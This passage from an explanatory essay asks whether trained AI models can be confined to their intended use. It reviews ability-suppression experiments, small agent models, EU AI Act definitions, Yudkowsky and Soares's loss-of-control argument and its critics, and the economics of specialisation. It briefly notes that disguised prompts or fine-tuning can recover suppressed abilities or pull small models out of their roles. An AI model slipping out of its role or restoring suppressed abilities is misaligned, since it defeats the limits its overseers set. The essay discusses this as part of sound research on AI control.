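A second experiment was closer to what the bank needs. In a model with half a billion weights, the researchers searched for combinations of layers and ranks that lowered scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, while penalising drops in other subjects. They found combinations that lowered the target scores with little damage to the others. The tests covered only five academic subjects, so they don't show what happened to the model's other abilities.

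Rauba and colleagues also tested whether a low rank removes an ability or only hides it. They asked a model whether brackets in a string were balanced, but told it to refuse and write a poem about the moon instead. At high rank, the model no longer gave the right answers, but a linear probe could still decode them from its last layer. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe did barely better than chance. This is good evidence that the low rank disrupted the computation. But a linear probe can miss information encoded in other ways, and the researchers report this test only for brackets, not for the suppressed school subjects.

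The paper acknowledges that computation is not necessarily localised, so lowering the rank of one layer may not entirely remove an ability. It also does not claim that a given rank corresponds to a given ability. Both cautions fit the findings that tasks share many components and that features overlap within a layer. The paper argues that repeated questions can't recover a suppressed ability unless the system raises the rank, but its statement on wider impact says that clever prompts or further fine-tuning might. None of the models in these experiments had much more than a billion weights, so the method is untested at the scale of commercial assistants.

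### Replacing the general model with a small one

If a role needs only a few skills, a company could use a smaller model from the start. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues this for *agents*, systems in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools. It says that an agent's instructions confine a powerful general model to a small part of what it can do, and that most of the agent's calls to the model are repetitive, so a small model fine-tuned for those calls should be enough. The paper counts most models under 10 billion weights as small, and estimates that running one with 7 billion costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

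To make the switch, a company would record its agent's calls to the large model, remove private data, and group the calls by task. It would then fine-tune a small model for each group, typically on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and keep the large model for calls that need it. Based on their own judgment rather than a trial, the researchers estimate that small models could handle 40%, 60% and 70% of the calls in three existing agents.

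The paper also considers the objection that larger models of the same generation usually do better even on specialised tasks, perhaps because they combine knowledge from many subjects and languages. For example, when a customer asks why a card stopped working abroad, the cause may be a fraud check, a travel setting or a foreign machine's limit, and general knowledge helps to tell which. The researchers reply that fine-tuning can make a small model reliable enough for one task, and that agents break complex problems into steps too simple to need broad understanding. This reply works best for steps such as extracting a date from a form, and is weaker for open conversation, where nobody has divided the problem in advance. The paper recommends larger models for open conversation.

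A small model is also not necessarily narrow. Most start with broad pretraining, and fine-tuning usually leaves other abilities in place. The smallest models in Lei and colleagues' tests were among the worst at staying in their role. One with 1.7 billion weights refused only 19% of plain out-of-scope questions and 1% of disguised ones. A small model may be safer because it is less capable at everything, including dangerous tasks, but its size doesn't stop it from attempting them.

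### Intended purpose and ability in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats a system's purpose separately from the abilities of the model inside it. The duties for a system depend largely on its intended purpose, so one that assesses people's creditworthiness faces stricter rules than an assistant that explains how to activate a card.

The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do. Such a model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, so a company can't take a broadly capable model out of this category by selling it only as a tax assistant.

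Ability is hard to measure, so the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a rough criterion. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. By a common estimate, training a language model takes six operations per weight for each training token. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 7 × 10²³ operations, so a model small enough to run on a home computer can still exceed the threshold.

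The criterion is only indicative, and the guidelines give examples of models that exceed the threshold, with 10²⁴ training operations, but do not count. One produces text but can only transcribe speech, so its range of tasks is too narrow. Another only plays chess or video games. A model trained with the same computing power on a broad range of text does count.

Fine-tuning rarely changes who is responsible for the model. As a guide, the Commission treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. A bank that fine-tunes a rented model on its own customer questions would almost always stay far below that threshold. The original provider therefore keeps the duties for the general-purpose model, and the bank has to meet any duties that apply to its assistant.

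## Does it follow that grown systems cannot be limited to their intended use?

Most ways of narrowing a general model are costly, incomplete or easy to get around. Researchers may not have found good methods yet. A more pessimistic explanation is that the difficulty comes from training itself, because nobody designs the inside of a trained network. The most prominent source for this line of thought is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president.

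### The argument in four steps

The two men draw a broader conclusion than one about intended use. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* puts it, they hold that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Applied to a system's intended use, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Training keeps whatever lowers the error.
2. On hard and varied tasks, general methods lower the error best.
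3. Designers do not choose the structure that results, and they cannot read it.
4. Designers who can neither choose nor read a structure cannot confine it to the task they had in mind.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the last step, which is easy to miss because it sounds obvious. To support the claim about general methods, Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to human thought, writing in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* of "mental gears that can be reused and adapted to lots of different scenarios".

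AlphaZero's chess network shows that being grown is not enough to make a system hard to confine. Gradient descent gave the network whatever weights lowered its error, and nobody chose them or can fully read them, but it still plays only chess. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines narrow and general-purpose systems partly by how well people can predict them. With a narrow system, people can predict the range of tasks and the kind of behaviour, though not each output. A chess program may find a move nobody foresaw, but it will not start doing something else. With a general-purpose model, people cannot reliably predict any of the three. Aguirre attributes this to the training text, which contains the products of many kinds of work, so a model has to learn something of each kind to predict the text well. Both kinds of system are grown, so the argument rests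 mainly on the claim about general methods.

### When general methods lower the error

The companion's example of two newcomers to a town also shows the limits of that claim. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that Alice, who memorises routes, may be faster on the ones she knows, while Beth, who studies the map, is better at reaching new places, avoiding rush-hour traffic and planning streets for another town. If training consisted only of Alice's three routes, Beth's advantages elsewhere would not lead gradient descent to favour her method, because journeys outside training don't affect the loss.

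Training therefore favours general methods when the data is so varied that memorising it is harder than learning the map. Pretraining on a large body of text comes much closer to this condition than training on a single game. The Othello networks represented little more of the board than they needed to predict legal moves, and in the study of simulated orbits the more accurate model was less suited to other physics problems. Even models trained on text seem to do arithmetic with many small rules of thumb.

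Networks with equally low error can also learn different structures. Of the two equally accurate transformers that Christensen and colleagues trained, only the one with the short window kept a reusable representation where they tested for one. So designers influence the structure, though they can't specify it in detail.

### Confining a network without reading it

In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" to whether experts understand what goes on inside AIs, but "Probably" to whether intelligence is understandable in principle. The "No" needs qualifying, because Merullo and colleagues understood one small circuit well enough to correct most of a model's mistakes by changing four attention heads. But nobody can yet determine everything a large model can do by reading its weights.

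Developers can sometimes confine a model without being able to read its internal workings. O'Brien and colleagues kept knowledge of biological hazards out of their models by screening the training documents. In gradient routing, developers decide before training which weights will learn an unwanted subject. A bank can prevent its assistant from transferring money by never connecting it to a payment tool. But if developers can't read a network, they can't be sure that it lacks an ability, because behavioural tests can't prove that the ability is absent.

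It helps to separate three things that people may mean when they say that a developer *cannot* limit a system:

- *No method could do it.* This is plausible when the unwanted ability is part of the wanted one, as in the drug-discovery system. Similarly, a system that repairs security flaws in software must be able to recognise them.
- *No known method does it.* Nobody has shown how to remove a widely used skill such as planning from a language model and leave the rest intact, or how to make a model keep to its role against every determined user.
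- *Known methods cost too much.* Filtering the data works well for some bodies of knowledge, but it takes a new pretraining run for each version of the model.

Only the first meaning would justify the conclusion in the form that Yudkowsky and Soares's premises suggest, but it applies to particular pairs of abilities, not to grown systems in general.

The answer also depends on whether the limit applies to what a model can do or to what people can do with it. Instructions, filters and withheld tools restrict use, but only while the developer controls access. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without these restrictions. Publication doesn't give the model abilities it lacks, although someone with enough data and computing power could train it to have them.

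### Humans as a precedent

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite humans as a grown system that did go far beyond the tasks that shaped it. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale descends miles below the surface. Humans have flown faster and dived deeper in machines they designed, although their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. Natural selection favored survival and reproduction, yet produced brains that can learn physics. Training might likewise give an AI system abilities its developers never asked for.

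The human case is good evidence that such an outcome is possible, but it is only one example, and natural selection also produced specialists such as the falcon and the whale. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) cites biological research for the claim that natural selection tends to favour specialists, because improving an organism for one way of life often makes it worse at others. If that is right, the human case does not show that training usually produces generalists.

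The ancestral environment also posed many different tasks. People had to track animals, make tools, raise children and win over rivals, which is more like pretraining on varied text than training on Othello moves. And a physicist today has spent many years learning physics. The precedent therefore supports the claim that a learned structure can serve new tasks after more training, but it is weaker support for the claim that a finished system can do them straight away. Yudkowsky and Soares may accept this, since they advise judging generality by how much a system learns, not by how much it knows.

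### Byrnes on who does the designing

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, objects to the analogy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI as broadly capable as people.) He breaks the analogy into three parts: an outer process, such as evolution or gradient descent, searches for an inner one, such as a brain or a trained model; the outer process does most of the design work; and the inner process is intelligent without further help from the outer one. Byrnes doubts that AGI will arise in a way that fits all three.

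One of Byrnes's reasons is that people invented and wrote all the well-known learning algorithms. Another is that automated search suits programs that take little computation to run and are extremely complicated, such as image classifiers, which have to capture what trucks look like from every side. Learning algorithms may run on a supercomputer for weeks, but they follow a few simple principles that people can work out for themselves. Byrnes therefore prefers a comparison in which engineers take the place of evolution. The genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking corresponds to the trained model.

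There is some evidence against Byrnes. The DNA models that Breslow and colleagues tested could work out a new rule from examples in their input, using a procedure that no engineer had written, so gradient descent can evidently find a simple learning procedure by itself. Byrnes grants that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, in a sense learns things in its early layers and applies them in later ones, but he doubts that this type of learning would be enough for AGI.

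Even if Byrnes is right, much of the problem of confinement remains. Engineers might understand every line of the code that does the learning and still be unable to read what it has learned, just as no one can tell from a person's genome which trades that person knows. Byrnes says he has no idea whether his scenario would make it easier to build safe AGI.

### Pope on culture as training data

Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that humans became so capable for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, so only genes carry information forward. Human culture preserves some of what people learn. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. By this estimate, even if only one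 ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

On this account, the brain became a general problem-solver because each generation learned from broader and better "training data", a process sometimes called science. It did not change suddenly through a small change in its design. Pope infers that AI systems should not suddenly become more general unless their training data becomes broader too. He also rejects the analogy that treats ancestral humans as a system in training and modern humans as the same system in use. He describes them as separate training runs whose results differ because their data did.

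*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* draws the opposite conclusion from this account. If human generality came from outside support and repeated improvement, AI systems should become more general, since they can receive both. People used each new ability to overcome the next obstacle, and AI systems that contribute to AI research or gather their own data might do the same. The response also disputes Pope's standard of evidence. It argues that human history must be some evidence about AI, because it would be strange to have exactly the same expectations of AI if civilisation had instead developed through millions of years of slow, steady progress. Pope accepts that AI systems contributing to AI research and gathering their own data could both lead to rapid progress, but he expects that progress to be less abrupt and less general than in the human case.

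Most of this dispute is about speed, and neither side discusses what Pope's account implies for narrow systems. If breadth comes from data, a network trained only on board games has no obvious way to learn physics, which agrees with the experiments on narrow data. A language model could learn far more, because its pretraining text is a large part of what human culture has preserved. Pope's view should therefore reassure a developer who uses narrow data much more than a company that gives a general model a narrow purpose.

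### Proposals to build tools instead

Several writers accept that general systems are hard to control and propose building something else. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler describes "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems would each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some would develop new services. Together, the systems could eventually do whatever a single general agent could.

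Drexler's proposal allows each system to have knowledge beyond its task. A good translation system needs broad knowledge of the world, even though its only job is to translate. The proposal therefore depends mainly on limiting how systems are used. It assumes that people can divide large jobs into well-specified tasks, and that a component with broad knowledge will perform only its assigned task. Lei and colleagues' tests of narrow roles cast doubt on the second assumption wherever outsiders can write the component's input.

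Aguirre considers a system dangerous when it combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, he counts systems with only one of these properties, such as a simple auction-bidding bot, a small language model or AlphaGo, among the least problematic. His "Tool AI" can include general-purpose models about as capable as people, if their controls are strong enough for their abilities. To keep developers from combining all three properties, he recommends legal caps on computing power and strict liability for harm, with exemptions for more limited systems.

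Aguirre agrees with much of the argument about grown systems and draws a political conclusion from it. He also thinks that for almost any discrete, well-defined task people can do, developers could probably construct a score and train a narrow system to outperform people. That is plausible for predicting the shape of a protein, but less so for running a school or settling a family dispute, because nobody can write down a score that captures success at those tasks.

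Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, go further and deny that human intelligence is general at all. In their view, people seem general because they don't notice the tasks they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, loses easily to any good chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

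Part of this disagreement is about words. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that human intelligence is not universal and that people can't match the best chess programs. Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, so they don't want systems to be permanently narrow. They would measure this intelligence by how fast it learns. Such a system would be very general by the companion's standard, which is how much a system learns. Each specialist it produced might be narrow, but whoever controlled the system could direct it to a different task.

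### Are specialists better at their own task?

The case for specialisation rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose a learner has seen the right answers for some inputs and must answer 0 or 1 for a new one. Among all conceivable rules that fit the known answers, half give 0 and half give 1, so every method is right half the time when averaged over all of them. A method does better only if it suits the problems it is used on. The theorem rules out a learner that is best at every conceivable problem, but it does not show that a chess specialist must beat a generalist, because real problems are not a random sample of conceivable ones and often have a lot in common.

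Goldfeder and colleagues add an argument from limited resources. If a system divides its effort among more and more tasks, each task's share approaches zero. But this ignores what the tasks share. Suppose a generalist divides a budget *E* equally among *N* tasks, and a fraction *q* of the effort on each task is equally useful for all the others. Then each task benefits from

*qE* + (1 − *q*)*E*/*N*

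With a budget of 100, a thousand tasks and *q* = 0.3, a generalist gets the benefit of about 30 units on each task. It should lose to a single specialist given all 100 units, but easily beat a thousand specialists that share the budget and get 0.1 units each. Both sides can therefore be right if one compares the generalist with a single specialist given the whole budget and the other compares it with a specialist for every task.

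Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar trade-off between reliability *R* and the range of tasks *C*:

*R* · *C* ≤ *f*(*B*)

where *f*(*B*) grows with the computing budget *B*. They present this as a conjecture, and their related claim that specialists gain more as their domain gets narrower assumes that domains are sufficiently independent. That assumption is the crux. If domains share little, covering more of them wastes capacity. If they share a lot, broad training may improve the narrow skill.

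Their example is Mini-Enedina, a language model with 37.5 million weights trained only on simulations of how beams bend. They report a perplexity of 1.08 and answers that always had a valid structure, though a valid structure doesn't guarantee correct numbers. They describe the model as deliberately incompetent at everything else. This shows that someone can build a narrow language model for a narrow technical job, but it is little evidence about harder jobs, because the training data came from validated solvers, programs that could already do the calculations.

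The evidence on harder skills conflicts. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the board-game programs are outstanding specialists. But in the parity experiments of Michaud and colleagues, no network learned the composite task without practising its components. Extra resources don't help a specialist much if gradient descent can't find the skill from narrow data.

### Many circuits or one procedure?

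Michaud and colleagues leave open what the generality of a large model consists of. It could be a large stock of separate circuits, each for its own task. Or it could be one unified procedure for solving problems, which the model applies to every subject. The two possibilities lead to different predictions about narrowing:

| | Separate circuits | One procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting what one task uses | Other tasks stay intact | All tasks get worse |
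| Fine-tuning on one task | Little effect on others | Broad gains or losses |
| Problems unlike any in training | Mostly fail | Often succeed |
| A small model for one job | Needs only that job's circuits | Needs the whole procedure |
| Best way to narrow the model | Remove the unwanted circuits | Leave out facts, or restrict use |

If the circuits are separate, the main obstacle to building a narrow model is finding them. Using one procedure, a developer could keep a model from learning about viruses, but the model could still reason about them once someone supplied the facts.

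Intermediate answers are possible because circuits can share parts. Suppose a model has 50 reusable parts and performs 1,000 tasks, each of which needs five parts chosen at random. The average part serves 100 tasks. Deleting one part that an unwanted task needs disables that task and about 100 others. Deleting all five removes everything the unwanted task used and damages about 42% of the other tasks. There are more than two million ways to choose five parts out of 50, so the model might also solve many problems that were not in its training. Such a model would be general and hard to narrow, even without a single procedure for everything.

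This also explains why suppressing an ability is easier than removing it. A developer can train the model not to combine those five parts, and it will then fail at the task. But the model still has all the parts for other uses, so a little further training can restore the combination.

The evidence so far best fits a mixture of shared and separate parts, and the mixture may differ by type of content. Facts seem relatively separable, since filtering out biology texts hardly affected performance on other subjects. The ability to use facts seems to be shared, because the same models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Li and Subramani compared the circuits for different tasks and found that they had many attention heads and layers in common but depended on largely different neurons. Yudkowsky and Soares's own image of reusable gears also suggests a set of shared parts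 more than a single procedure.

The answer may differ between networks. In the pruning experiments of Michaud and colleagues, the random seed strongly affected how entangled two skills were. Some commercial models also send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, which Goldfeder and colleagues regard as specialisation inside a seemingly general model. But training determines what each sub-network does, so these divisions need not match subjects that a developer might want to remove, such as medicine or law.

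A direct test would be to remove one ability so thoroughly that the model relearns it no faster than a model that never had it, then count how many other abilities got worse. Repeating this for many abilities in models of different sizes would show whether abilities overlap more or less in larger models.

### Why general models win customers

Developers may also prefer general systems to narrow ones for an economic reason unrelated to circuits. *Why might people build AGI rather than better narrow AIs?* points out that building a separate system for every task would be very expensive, while one general system can serve many. The general system has this advantage only if it doesn't lose too much ability on each task or need too much extra computing power.

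Let a general model cost *G* to train and *a* to adapt to each use, and let a specialist cost *s* to build from the start. The general model is cheaper once the number of uses exceeds

*G* / (*s* − *a*)

If a general model costs $500 million, each adaptation $100,000 and each specialist model $5 million, the general model becomes cheaper overall from the 103rd use. A company that sells access to thousands of customers passes that point easily. Aguirre describes a larger incentive: AI companies hope to replace much of human labour and capture part of the world's annual output of about $100 trillion, and a general system can compete for far more of that work than a specialist can.

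Goldfeder and colleagues expect competition to favour specialist models, because customers will abandon models that are too expensive or not accurate enough. This is most likely where a small gain in accuracy is worth a great deal, or where one task recurs millions of times, since a small specialist model can cost much less to run.

None of this bears on whether developers can build narrow systems. Companies might prefer one general model because it is cheaper than a thousand specialists, even if removing an ability were easy. They could still train specialists on narrow data, in domains where that works, if removal were impossible. Governments can also change the economic obstacle more easily than the technical one. Aguirre's strict liability would make the most capable and autonomous general systems more expensive, and his exemptions would make limited ones relatively cheaper, without any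 advance in neural network science.
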